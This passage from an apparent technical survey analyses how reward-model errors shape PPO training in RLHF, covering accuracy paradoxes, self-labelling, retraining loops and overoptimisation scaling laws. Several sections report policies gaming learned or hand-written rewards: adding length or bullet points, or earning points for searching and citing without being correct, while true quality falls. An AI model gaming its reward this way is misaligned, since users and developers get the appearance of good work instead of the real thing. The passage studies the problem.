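Errors on responses that the initial policy rarely gives also do little harm, but only for a limited time. Suppose features have length 1 and the scores are wrong by at most 1. The theorem then guarantees that the policy at training time t is within 0.01 of the one trained on the true reward (in total variation distance) if the affected responses have an initial probability below 0.02·e^(−10t). This limit is about one in a million at t = 1 and 10⁻⁴⁵ at t = 10. The error in the earlier rare-overrating example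 may therefore hardly matter early in training, even though the overrated responses dominate the best penalised policy at β = 0.1.

Surprisingly, some reward model errors are beneficial. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, the policy concentrates on it and the best response becomes rarer, as in the earlier case of coverage collapse. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1 removes the incentive to concentrate on it without changing which response is best.

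For example, suppose a policy starts with probabilities of 1% for the best response, 93% for the mediocre one and 6% for a single bad one. Under the true reward, the probability of the best response first falls to about 0.13%, and gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 needs roughly 44,000 steps to reach an expected true reward of 0.9. Scoring the mediocre response at −1 instead reduces this to about 330 steps.

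Initial reward variance would predict the opposite, since it is 0.18 under the true reward and only 0.04 under the wrong one. But under the true reward, the variance falls to about 0.001 as the policy settles on the mediocre response. Shang and colleagues note that in their theorem, too, the slower reward starts with the higher variance, which then collapses during training.

### How strong is the separation?

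Shang and colleagues prove bounds on the two training times when features are orthonormal, which amounts to a separate logit for each response. Let p be the initial probability of the best response. Training on the true reward takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), while training on the altered reward takes at most another constant times p^(−1). The difference grows without limit as p approaches zero.

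The ratio of the bounds grows only as p^(−1/13), so making it ten times larger requires p to be 10¹³ times smaller. Because of the constants, p must be even smaller for the first bound to exceed the second. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and a target of 0.9, the bounds are about 0.0002·p^(−14/13) and 200/p, so p must be below about 10⁻⁷⁸. The theorem also requires the mediocre response to start with a probability above 90%.

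Errors in the reward model can help more than these bounds show. In the example with one bad response, the time under the true reward grows roughly as 1/p² instead of p^(−14/13). So although the theorem proves that beneficial errors exist, direct calculation better shows how much they can help.

Similarity between responses can weaken or reverse the effect. If the features of the mediocre and best responses have a negative inner product, raising one lowers the other and the delay grows. If the two responses are very similar, giving the mediocre one a decent score can be necessary for reaching the best one. Good and mediocre answers to the same question are often similar, so developers can't assume that lowering the scores of mediocre answers will help.

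In an experiment with automatically checked rewards, a stricter reward sometimes helped training and sometimes hurt it. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to satisfy two formal constraints in each answer. In some runs each satisfied constraint earned 0.5, and in others only fully correct answers earned any reward. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with the stricter reward. In other such cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

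### Can a better accuracy measure predict the result?

Shang and colleagues used their categories to adjust ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a wrong ordering as an error if every worse response in the comparison scores below the policy's average. To test it, they used RLOO to train four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on each of 13 reward models. ArmoRM was again the true reward.

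The adjusted measure usually predicted the increase in true reward better than standard accuracy did, but its correlation with the increase stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce did not help consistently. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted results much better than accuracy on a general benchmark.

One reason for the weak correlations is that a ranking leaves out the size of the differences. The four-response example suggests another reason, which is that accuracy averages over all pairs, while the outcome can depend on a single pair that involves the highest-scoring response.

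### Evidence from PPO itself

Several studies have compared reward-model accuracy with results after PPO training. In an early one, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of the T5 language model to answer factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones.

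The evidence that moderate accuracy is better is weak, because other reward models scored the results. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely above the 69%, 77% and 70% of the most accurate reward models used for training, so the apparent advantage may partly reflect the scoring models' errors. Reward variance doesn't consistently explain the pattern. The reward models that led to the best results gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality.

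Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *RewardBench 2*. In most categories of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. They ran PPO with 17 reward models on Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Task average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
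| Three deliberately poor ones | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Five from another model family or trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Very low accuracy clearly hurt the PPO result. Within the first group, higher accuracy brought no visible gain above a score of about 50, and the reward model with the highest score gave almost no improvement over the starting policy. Without the three poor models, the published figures imply a correlation of about −0.72 between benchmark score and PPO result. Most of this negative correlation comes from the mismatched group, so it does not mean that accuracy itself lowers performance.

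The same benchmark predicted best-of-N results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. This fits the theory that best-of-N needs only a correct ranking. For PPO, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint across various training settings, which hides slow progress and any later decline. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but not sufficient.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.2-1B. Three kinds of reward model performed alike in best-of-N sampling, but policies trained with PPO on two of them quickly got worse. The "variance" in the paper's title is uncertainty about the reward of a single response, not the spread of scores across responses.

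Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. Two of these reward models had nearly equal accuracy on a standard benchmark, 74.1% and 74.7%. The researchers then used each one to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with the first reward model and collapsed with the second.

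When the first judge chose correctly, its reasons failed to match a reference explanation in 40% of cases, compared with 59% for the second. For example, a judge might prefer the right answer for its bullet points when that answer is actually better because it is more considerate. The benchmark would still count this verdict as correct, but PPO can then train a model to add bullet points without making its answers more considerate.

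Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated with the result after PPO at only 0.22 to 0.38. A score that also required sound reasons correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. However, the team tested few judges and had trained two of them to do well on that score, so the high correlations may not hold for other reward models.

It is still unclear whether a better benchmark can solve the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

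The PPO studies compare benchmark scores with outcomes but do not isolate the effect of reward variance. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues examine the mechanisms, but they mainly use RLOO and also try GRPO, neither of which has PPO's critic. Low reward variance might hurt PPO more than it hurts these methods, because the critic's errors could exceed the small score differences that PPO has to detect.

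### How this fits the ε bounds

The earlier bound of 2ε + Δ on the loss of true reward covers the worst case, so a smaller ε lowers the bound but not necessarily the loss. In the four-response example, model 2 has the smaller ε and the lower bound, 0.93 against 1.17 for model 1. After perfect optimisation, however, the actual loss is 0.6 with model 2 and 0 with model 1.

Beneficial errors are compatible with the bound for the same reason. Scoring the mediocre response at −1 instead of 0.8 makes ε equal 0.9, but the policy that is best for this learned reward loses nothing. The error neither underrates the best policy's responses nor overrates the trained policy's.

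A small ε also limits how flat a learned reward can be. The standard deviations of the learned and true rewards over a policy's responses differ by at most ε, because the standard deviation of the error cannot exceed ε. In the Pythia experiment, squeezing the true reward lowered its standard deviation from 0.51 to 0.33. The squeezed reward therefore had an ε of at least 0.17 on the common scale, even though it ranked responses perfectly. A reward model with a tiny ε can be flat only where the true reward is nearly flat too, and there PPO would start slowly even with a perfect reward model.

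For a fixed training budget, PPO's speed affects the bound through the optimisation gap Δ. Suppose one reward model has an ε of 0.05 but leaves a gap of 0.30 when the budget runs out, while another has an ε of 0.10 and leaves a gap of 0.05. The bounds are 0.40 and 0.25, so the less accurate reward model has the better guarantee. If training continues until both gaps are negligible, the bounds become 0.10 and 0.20, and the more accurate model has the better guarantee.

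## What happens when the reward model is retrained before or during PPO?

If developers finish retraining the reward model before PPO starts, the convergence theory doesn't change, because PPO still optimizes a fixed objective, though the reward error and other properties of r̂ may differ. If they retrain it while PPO runs, the objective changes, and the convergence proof holds only if those changes die out or stay slow compared with the policy updates. Whether the policy improves depends largely on the new labels, because fresh human comparisons add information about r\* and labels that the reward model generates do not.

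### Self-labelling before PPO

To save on human labels, Chenghua Huang and colleagues train a seed reward model on 15% of the human comparisons and then repeat three steps:

1. Score both answers in every unlabelled pair. A logistic function turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the answer is good.
2. Keep the confident pairs. At first, one answer must be above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. Later rounds keep pairs that differ by at least 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad.
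3. Retrain on these pairs and the data from earlier rounds, treating the higher-scoring answer as the winner.

The process stops when too few pairs pass the filter. The first filter is lenient, since a pair scored 0.56 and 0.44 passes. If the scores are Bradley–Terry rewards passed through a sigmoid, the underlying rewards differ by 0.48, so people would prefer the higher-scoring answer only 62% of the time even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

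### Does accuracy always rise?

According to Theorem 1 in the paper's appendix, accuracy never falls and the reward models converge to a fixed point if the seed model is right more than half the time and the confident predictions in every round are also right more than half the time. Accuracy here means the share of answers that the reward model correctly classifies as good or bad.

The proof includes the claim that training on mostly correct labels improves the model. But a model's own mistakes follow patterns, and retraining can spread those patterns to new cases. The claim would be reasonable if the wrong labels were random, because the errors would tend to cancel with enough data.

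Suppose a reward model classifies 100 answers and is confident about 60 of them. Its labels for those 60 happen to match the simple rule that long answers are good and short ones are bad. The rule works less well on the other 40 answers.

| Answers | Number | Correct before retraining | Correct under the length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Unsure | 40 | 26 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 70 |

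The confident labels are 90% correct, well above what the theorem requires. A retrained model that has learned the length rule fits all of them, yet its accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%. Keeping the original human labels in the training data makes such a drop less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Even if accuracy never fell and therefore converged, the reward model could keep changing which answers it gets wrong. The theorem also allows the final accuracy to equal the initial one.

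Chenghua Huang and colleagues themselves report a counterexample in which the validation accuracy of Llama 2 13B fell in the second round on UltraFeedback. They conclude that more data of a similar kind can harm the model.

### Higher accuracy doesn't imply a smaller ε

The appendix combines Theorem 1 with its theorem on PPO, which assumes a uniform reward error of at most ε. According to the appendix, self-labelling reduces ε, so PPO ends closer to the best policy. But high accuracy does not guarantee a small ε, as the earlier example of halved rewards showed.

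Retraining can even improve the reward model's accuracy while making ε worse. The loss penalises a pair until the winner's score exceeds the loser's by a set margin, however small the true difference is. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, but the reward model scores them 0.5 and 0.6, so the order is wrong and ε is 0.1. If retraining corrects the order but imposes a margin of 1, accuracy on this pair rises from 0 to 100% and ε rises to 0.45.

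### What self-labelling achieved

The method still worked well in the experiments. The table shows the share of test pairs that reward models based on Llama 3 8B ranked in the same order as the labels.

| Dataset | 15% of labels | 15% plus self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (conversations) | 56.9% | 68.56% | 70.45% |
| Summaries | 58.01% | 68.42% | 68.61% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.54% | 74.46% | 73.92% |
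| Stack Overflow | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

Across three models and these four datasets, self-labelling raised accuracy by 7.88 percentage points on average and ended 0.3 points below training on all labels. On HH-RLHF, starting from 60% of the human labels gave 71.83% accuracy, slightly more than using all of them. The comparison doesn't include a seed model trained for longer on the same 15%, so extra training steps may explain part of the gain.

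The team then ran PPO with the finished reward models for HH-RLHF and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies. Each cell shows wins, ties and losses for the policy trained with the self-labelled reward model.

| Benchmark and model | Against PPO with all labels | Against the model before PPO |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Llama 3 8B | 96 / 110 / 114 | 116 / 112 / 92 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral 7B | 61 / 214 / 45 | 73 / 199 / 48 |
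| Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B | 62 / 363 / 75 | 70 / 379 / 51 |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral 7B | 34 / 442 / 24 | 41 / 435 / 24 |

If we ignore ties and treat the comparisons as independent, then at the 5% level no result differs significantly from PPO with all labels, and only the two Mistral results differ significantly from the model before PPO. Self-labelling therefore seems to need fewer labels without an obvious loss of quality, but the gains from PPO were modest.

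In principle, the improved policy could generate new responses for another round of reward model training. Chenghua Huang and colleagues did not try this because PPO takes a lot of compute to run.

### The cost of a moving reward

When the reward changes during PPO, the argument for gradient ascent needs an extra term. Let r̂_t be the reward model at step t, Ĵ_t its objective, and v_t the largest change in any score between r̂_t and r̂_{t+1}. Each policy step still brings the usual gain on the current objective, but switching to the next reward model can then lower the new policy's score by up to v_t. With exact gradients and a step size η of at most 1/L, therefore,

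Ĵ_{t+1}(θ_{t+1}) ≥ Ĵ_t(θ_t) + (η/2) |∇Ĵ_t(θ_t)|² − v_t.

Let V be the sum of all v_t over n steps, and let Δ₀ be an upper limit on the final objective minus the initial one. Adding the inequalities for all steps gives

smallest |∇Ĵ_t(θ_t)|² ≤ average |∇Ĵ_t(θ_t)|² ≤ 2Δ₀/(ηn) + 2V/(ηn).

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy doesn't affect the extra term, because the penalty is the same before and after the switch. PPO's gradient errors again add the average of |b|². These errors may grow after each retraining, since the critic's predictions are still based on the old reward.

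The table shows the bound for Δ₀ = 1 and η = 0.01.

| Changes to the reward | After 20,000 steps | After 2,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 20 retrainings in total, each changing scores by up to 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Every step changes scores by up to 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.2001 |

If the reward changes by a constant v per step, the bound can't fall below 2v/η, however long training runs. A smaller policy step size η raises this floor. For the bound to approach zero at a fixed step size, the total change V must grow more slowly than the number of steps.

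In some cases, the extra term is close to the actual effect of retraining on the average squared gradient. Suppose two responses score 1 and 0, and retraining swaps their scores each time the policy has nearly finished moving to the higher-scoring one. Each move raises the objective by almost 1. With small steps, this gain is close to the sum of η|∇Ĵ_t|² over the move, so the average squared gradient is about V/(ηn), half the extra term. The learned reward rises in every round while the policy alternates between the same two responses.

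The bound also has a weakness that the fixed-reward bound lacks, because the step with the smallest gradient may have used a reward model that developers have since replaced.

A useful correction to the reward model can add little to the bound. In the earlier example of the invented citation, lowering that response's learned reward from 1.0 to 0.2 makes the best policy for r̂ also the best for r\*. This change has a V of 0.8 and adds only 0.008 to the bound after 20,000 steps. A reward model that keeps changing without becoming more accurate adds much more.

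### What fresh labels can correct

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes iterative RLHF as repeated rounds of fitting the reward model to all comparisons so far, optimising the policy, and collecting human comparisons of the new policy's responses.

Having labelers compare responses from the trained policy quickly exposes those that the reward model overrates. In the earlier rare-overrating example, only 0.02% of random pairs from the reference policy contain one overrated response and one ordinary one, compared with 43% of pairs from the policy trained at β = 0.1. Labelers can therefore correct the mistake with far fewer comparisons if the pairs come from the trained policy.

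Responses that the reward model underrates are harder to find, because the policy stops producing them. If r̂ scores the best response 0.5 below the others, then at β = 0.05 the optimal penalised policy gives that response odds e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times lower than the reference policy does. Li, Oh and Li cite a proof that relying on the policy's own randomness can require a number of samples exponential in 1/β.

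Xiong and colleagues avoid this by exploring deliberately. In each round, the main policy maximises the penalised reward under the current r̂. A second policy, kept within a KL limit, gives responses whose scores are most uncertain relative to the main policy's. Labelers then compare one response from each policy.

For linear rewards with d features, about d²/(γ²τ²) comparisons are enough to come within τ of the penalised optimum, up to logarithmic factors, where γ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function. The initial data don't need to cover the best policy. Each informative comparison reduces the uncertainty in one direction of the d-dimensional feature space, so only a limited number of comparisons can still be very uncertain.

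The guarantee applies to the best round, which developers have to identify with validation data, and it assumes an exact policy optimiser instead of PPO. It also requires roughly d log d rounds of labelling, where d is the number of features. For LLaMA 7B, which has 4,096 features, that is about 44,000 rounds.

The experiments used three rounds and DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. A larger reward model replaced human judgement. DPO reached an average score of 2.15 with 77,000 comparisons fixed in advance, and 2.67 with 25,000 initial comparisons and 52,000 fresh ones. Another method reached 2.59 without fresh labels by training in stages on samples chosen by a learned reward model, so fresh labels added little to what better use of the old ones could achieve.

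Adding an exploration bonus to the reward model's training objective doesn't always help. Several methods use a bonus that increases with r̂'s maximum penalised score, so that r̂ gives optimistic scores to untested responses. Li, Oh and Li prove that with a KL penalty this bonus leaves the resulting policies unchanged. The reason is that raising the free constant for each prompt increases the bonus without changing the preference loss or the best policy, so the bonus gives no incentive to explore unless something else fixes that constant. Their replacement bonus favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

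### Four rounds of retraining with PPO

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the whole loop with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled the comparisons. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model from the same base, and ran 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

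In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. The gap between learned and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

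Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. That model had four times as much data by the last round, which explains some of its advantage. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also clearly beat those from the first round, so fresh responses helped even without more data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one, at least for the smaller models.

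The results also depended on the policy's starting point in each round. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. It also avoids the moving-reward problem, because the reward is fixed within each PPO run. When training instead continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy. A policy that has almost stopped giving good responses learns slowly even from a corrected reward, as we would expect from the coverage results. Policies that started from a mixture of old and new weights improved steadily, but the worst runs did not recover.

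Wolf and colleagues also ask whether repeated retraining must converge. They call a reward model stable if retraining it on responses from the policy it produced leaves it unchanged. An existing theorem guarantees fast convergence to a unique stable model if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex and the policy's responses change only gradually with the reward model. PPO generally violates the last condition, because a small change in the reward can produce a very different policy.

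The closed form of the best penalised policy shows how much this depends on β. At their β of 0.0001, changing the score difference between two responses by 0.001 multiplies the odds of one over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.1, the same change alters the odds by about 1%. A stronger penalty therefore makes the loop more likely to settle, but a stable reward model can still underrate a good response that its policy never gives.

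### The policy as a source of hard examples

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe joint training as a minimax problem. The policy is trained, subject to a KL penalty, to produce responses on which the reward model has a high loss, and the reward model is trained to lower that loss. The policy still trains in the usual way. Their main lemma is that a step towards higher learned reward also raises the reward model's loss.

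The lemma assumes most of what it concludes. Its conditions are that such a step increases the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's responses, that the loss rises at least in proportion, and that the KL penalty doesn't cancel the increase. The first condition describes overoptimisation and often holds late in training. It fails if the highest-scoring responses are the ones scored accurately, because PPO then moves the policy away from the errors.

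The paper also does not prove that the joint training converges. Minimax problems can cycle even in simple cases. For example, if one player changes x to lower the product xy and the other changes y to raise it, small alternating gradient steps circle the solution at (0, 0) without approaching it.

The method uses no new human labels. The reward model has an added output that predicts the average score for each prompt. Retraining treats responses above this average as good and those below it as bad, and pushes their scores apart. At first it skips responses close to the average, but at the default setting it uses all responses from halfway through training.

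This can reinforce the errors that PPO exploits. In the earlier example, the answer with the invented citation has a learned reward of 1.0, while the base model's average is 0.68. The method would therefore label that answer good and raise its score further.

The measured gains were small but broad. With one policy, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. It reached 76.5% when the policy stayed frozen and 76.4% after more training on existing comparisons. These experiments used GRPO and two other critic-free methods, not PPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy's length-adjusted win rate was 51.7% with the original reward model and 53.3% when both models trained together. Here too, a new policy trained on the finished, fixed reward model did slightly better, reaching 54.2%.

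### Bilevel and two-timescale analyses

Another line of theory treats training the two models as a bilevel problem. The policy maximises the current learned reward at the lower level, and the reward model minimises its preference loss on that policy's responses at the upper level (*Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity*, 2024).

Ordinary retraining takes the responses as given. The full derivative of the upper-level loss, called the hypergradient, also includes the effect of the reward model's weights w on the policy. For the exact penalised policy and a pair of responses y and y′, the closed form gives this extra term as

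(1/β) · covariance of the pair's loss with ∇r̂(x, y) + ∇r̂(x, y′),

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to w. The term can be large when the KL penalty is weak. For a neural policy there is no efficient way to compute it exactly.

*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) replaces the requirement that the policy be optimal with a penalty on how far it falls short. In *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization*, Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024) use such a penalty for neural networks. They train one policy on the learned reward alone and another on a mixture of the reward and the preference objective, then combine the two policies' gradients to estimate the hypergradient. Coming within τ of the best upper-level value takes on the order of τ^(−7/2) samples, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. The proof assumes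 that a small upper-level gradient implies a nearly optimal value, which rules out poor stationary points.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) gives a convergence rate for a related problem, learning a reward from an expert's behaviour. After K reward updates, the average squared hypergradient is of order 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many updates. The inner loop also has to lengthen in proportion to the fourth root of the update number.

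Two-timescale methods avoid a long inner loop by updating both models continuously while letting the policy learn faster. This can work because of the moving-reward bound. If each policy step has size η and each reward update changes scores by at most v, the floor 2v/η disappears as v/η goes to zero. According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), early work on bilevel reinforcement learning often used such updates. Most existing analyses don't extend to policies with explicit constraints.

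Even an exact solution to the bilevel problem may not recover the true reward, because a less accurate reward model can have a lower loss if it changes which responses the policy gives. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β is 0.5. Labelers compare two independent samples from the policy, and the Bradley–Terry loss gives each of two identical samples a 50% chance of being preferred. With the true reward, the policy gives the worse response 12% of the time and the expected loss is 0.670. If the learned difference in reward is only 0.5, the policy gives the worse response 27% of the time, but the loss falls to 0.660 because more pairs contain two different responses, and preferences between different responses are easier to predict.

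## Do real PPO training runs behave as the theory says?

Real PPO runs behave partly as the theory says. They usually raise the learned reward until it levels off, as the convergence theorems suggest. True reward tends to rise at first and then often falls, which is consistent with the error bounds but doesn't follow from them. Most runs also break some of the theorems' assumptions. Several of these violations seem to do little harm, but an inaccurate critic can ruin a run.

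### What a flat reward curve proves

Chenghua Huang and colleagues plot the reward during PPO for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF, and say that both models converge at around 1,200 steps. They plot the learned reward, so the curve is evidence about Ĵ and not about J\*.

Even for Ĵ, the plateau has several possible explanations. The team passed each raw score through a logistic function and rescaled the result to between −1 and 1, which compresses high scores. Ignoring a clipping constant in their formula, raising the raw score from 3 to 6 moves the plotted value only from 0.91 to 0.995. PPO trained on these rescaled rewards, so it may have had little left to gain once most responses scored highly. The settings also included a target KL divergence of 0.1, which may have kept the policy from reaching a stationary point.

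The only outside check was GPT-4's comparison of the finished policies, which can't show whether true reward peaked earlier in the run. In one published example, a user asks for help with handwriting, and the trained Mistral policy advises practising writing and drawing a lot. GPT-4 scored this answer 2 out of 5 and the answer from the model before PPO 1 out of 5.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found that KL divergence, response length and perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to the model) are better indicators of a PPO run's stability than reward or loss. They recommend monitoring these as well.

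### Tracking true reward during PPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers, whose judgments would cost too much to collect at every step of a run. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 comparisons. The team kept a tenth of these for validation and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then ran PPO against each small model, without a KL penalty, and recorded the scores from both that model and the gold model. The policy in the main experiment had 1.2 billion parameters.

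The learned reward kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. Measured from the initial policy's score, the gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − γ log d),

where α and γ are fitted constants (the paper writes β for γ). The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, so d is roughly proportional to training time.

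The slope of this curve is α − γ log d − γ, which is zero at

d_peak = exp(α/γ − 1).

At that point the gold score is γ·d_peak. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/γ), which is 2.7 times as far from the initial policy, at 7.4 times the KL divergence.

The formula can't hold for every d. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, and for large d it falls without limit. But with a finite reward error ε, a policy with a higher learned reward than the initial policy can't have lost more than 2ε of true reward.

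### What a better reward model buys

For PPO, the same α fitted reward models of every size, while γ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The table uses invented values and α = 0.6 to show the effect of a lower γ.

| γ | Gold score at a KL of 7.4 | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.82 | 7.4 | 0.82 | 55 |
| 0.24 | 0.98 | 20 | 1.08 | 148 |
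| 0.20 | 1.09 | 55 | 1.48 | 403 |

At a KL divergence of 1, log d is zero, so the formula gives a gold score of α for every reward model. As the policy moves further from its starting point, a larger reward model gives a higher gold score at the same distance and lets training continue for longer before the score falls. Developers who switch to a larger reward model but stop training where the score peaked with the smaller one get only the first benefit.

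The peak is hard to predict accurately because α/γ is in an exponent. Lowering γ from 0.20 to 0.19 moves the peak from a KL of 55 to 75.

More comparisons also raised gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how α and γ change with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes were barely better than chance, and going over the same data again barely helped. Guessing would give a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over them gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

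A larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold scores.

The KL penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the value of β. At a given distance, a penalty raised the learned reward but not the gold score. The closed form accounts for the higher learned reward, since the best penalised policy has the highest learned reward of any policy at its distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may depend on their hyperparameters.

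The earlier example of independent, normally distributed errors suggests that random noise in the reward model would not explain the fall in gold score. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, a response's expected gold score is 80% of its learned reward (both measured from their averages), so the expected gold score rises whenever the learned reward does. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the comparisons. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

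The experiment leaves out one source of error, because the gold model is itself only an approximation of what people want.

### Replications and revisions

Other teams have found the same rise and fall, but the formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula to methods that train directly on preferences, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fit the data about as well as the formula.

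Wolf and colleagues found that their first-round PPO policies fell below a gold score of zero at high KL divergence. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold scores than those with 70 million. The distributions of learned and gold scores first grew more alike, then became less alike at high KL divergence, even in later rounds where their averages stayed close.

Three studies from 2026 report similar declines with other kinds of reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained policies to write stories, with language models judging which of two stories was better. A judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the gold ratings. *Rubric Dropout* covers training on written grading criteria, and *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose hand-built reward added up points for searching, citing, formatting and being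 correct.

| Study | Earlier true score | Later true score |
|---|---|---|
| Raychev and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons first | 803 (Elo rating, peak) | 501 at step 460 |
| *Rubric Dropout*, medical questions | 31.2% (peak, near step 240) | 28.2% on average over steps 400–600 |
| *Rubric Dropout*, science questions | 67.5% (peak) | 50.4% on average over steps 400–600 |
| *What Broke &amp; Why* | 26.8% exact answers | 19.9% |

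None of the three ran PPO on a numerical reward fitted to preferences, so they support the general pattern rather than the PPO formula. They also show that a hand-written reward can fail in the same way as a learned one. The search agent, for example, earned points for searching and citing without being correct, which was harder.

Such measurements also give a lower limit on ε, because the gap between learned and true score can change by at most 2ε between any two policies. In the medical run, the gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points, so ε was at least 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1.

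The story-writing experiments also fit the earlier evidence on ranking accuracy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but judges that answered directly produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. By step 460, the policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 501, while one trained with an untrained version of that judge scored 542. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

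Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address the question that Gao and colleagues left open, which is how the gain depends on the number of comparisons M. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. If K is the policy's KL divergence from the base policy, its gain in true reward is at most

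s √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. The most a policy can do is to pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant ones, and the highest of n normal values grows only as √(2 log n). Doubling a gain limited by data therefore takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons.

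The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The data clearly show diminishing returns but barely distinguish √log M from log M. Over this range, √log M grows by only 40%.

The upper bound applies to any policy, including one trained with PPO, but Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N sampling and an approximation of the best penalised policy. They recommend letting K grow like log M, which would mean a KL divergence of about 13 for 300,000 comparisons if p is 1. This isn't a stopping rule for PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same score.

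*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of best-of-N and similar methods in which true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In the earlier example with the invented citation, true reward falls from the start because the learned and true rewards are negatively correlated over the base model's responses.

### Small steps can still lead far away

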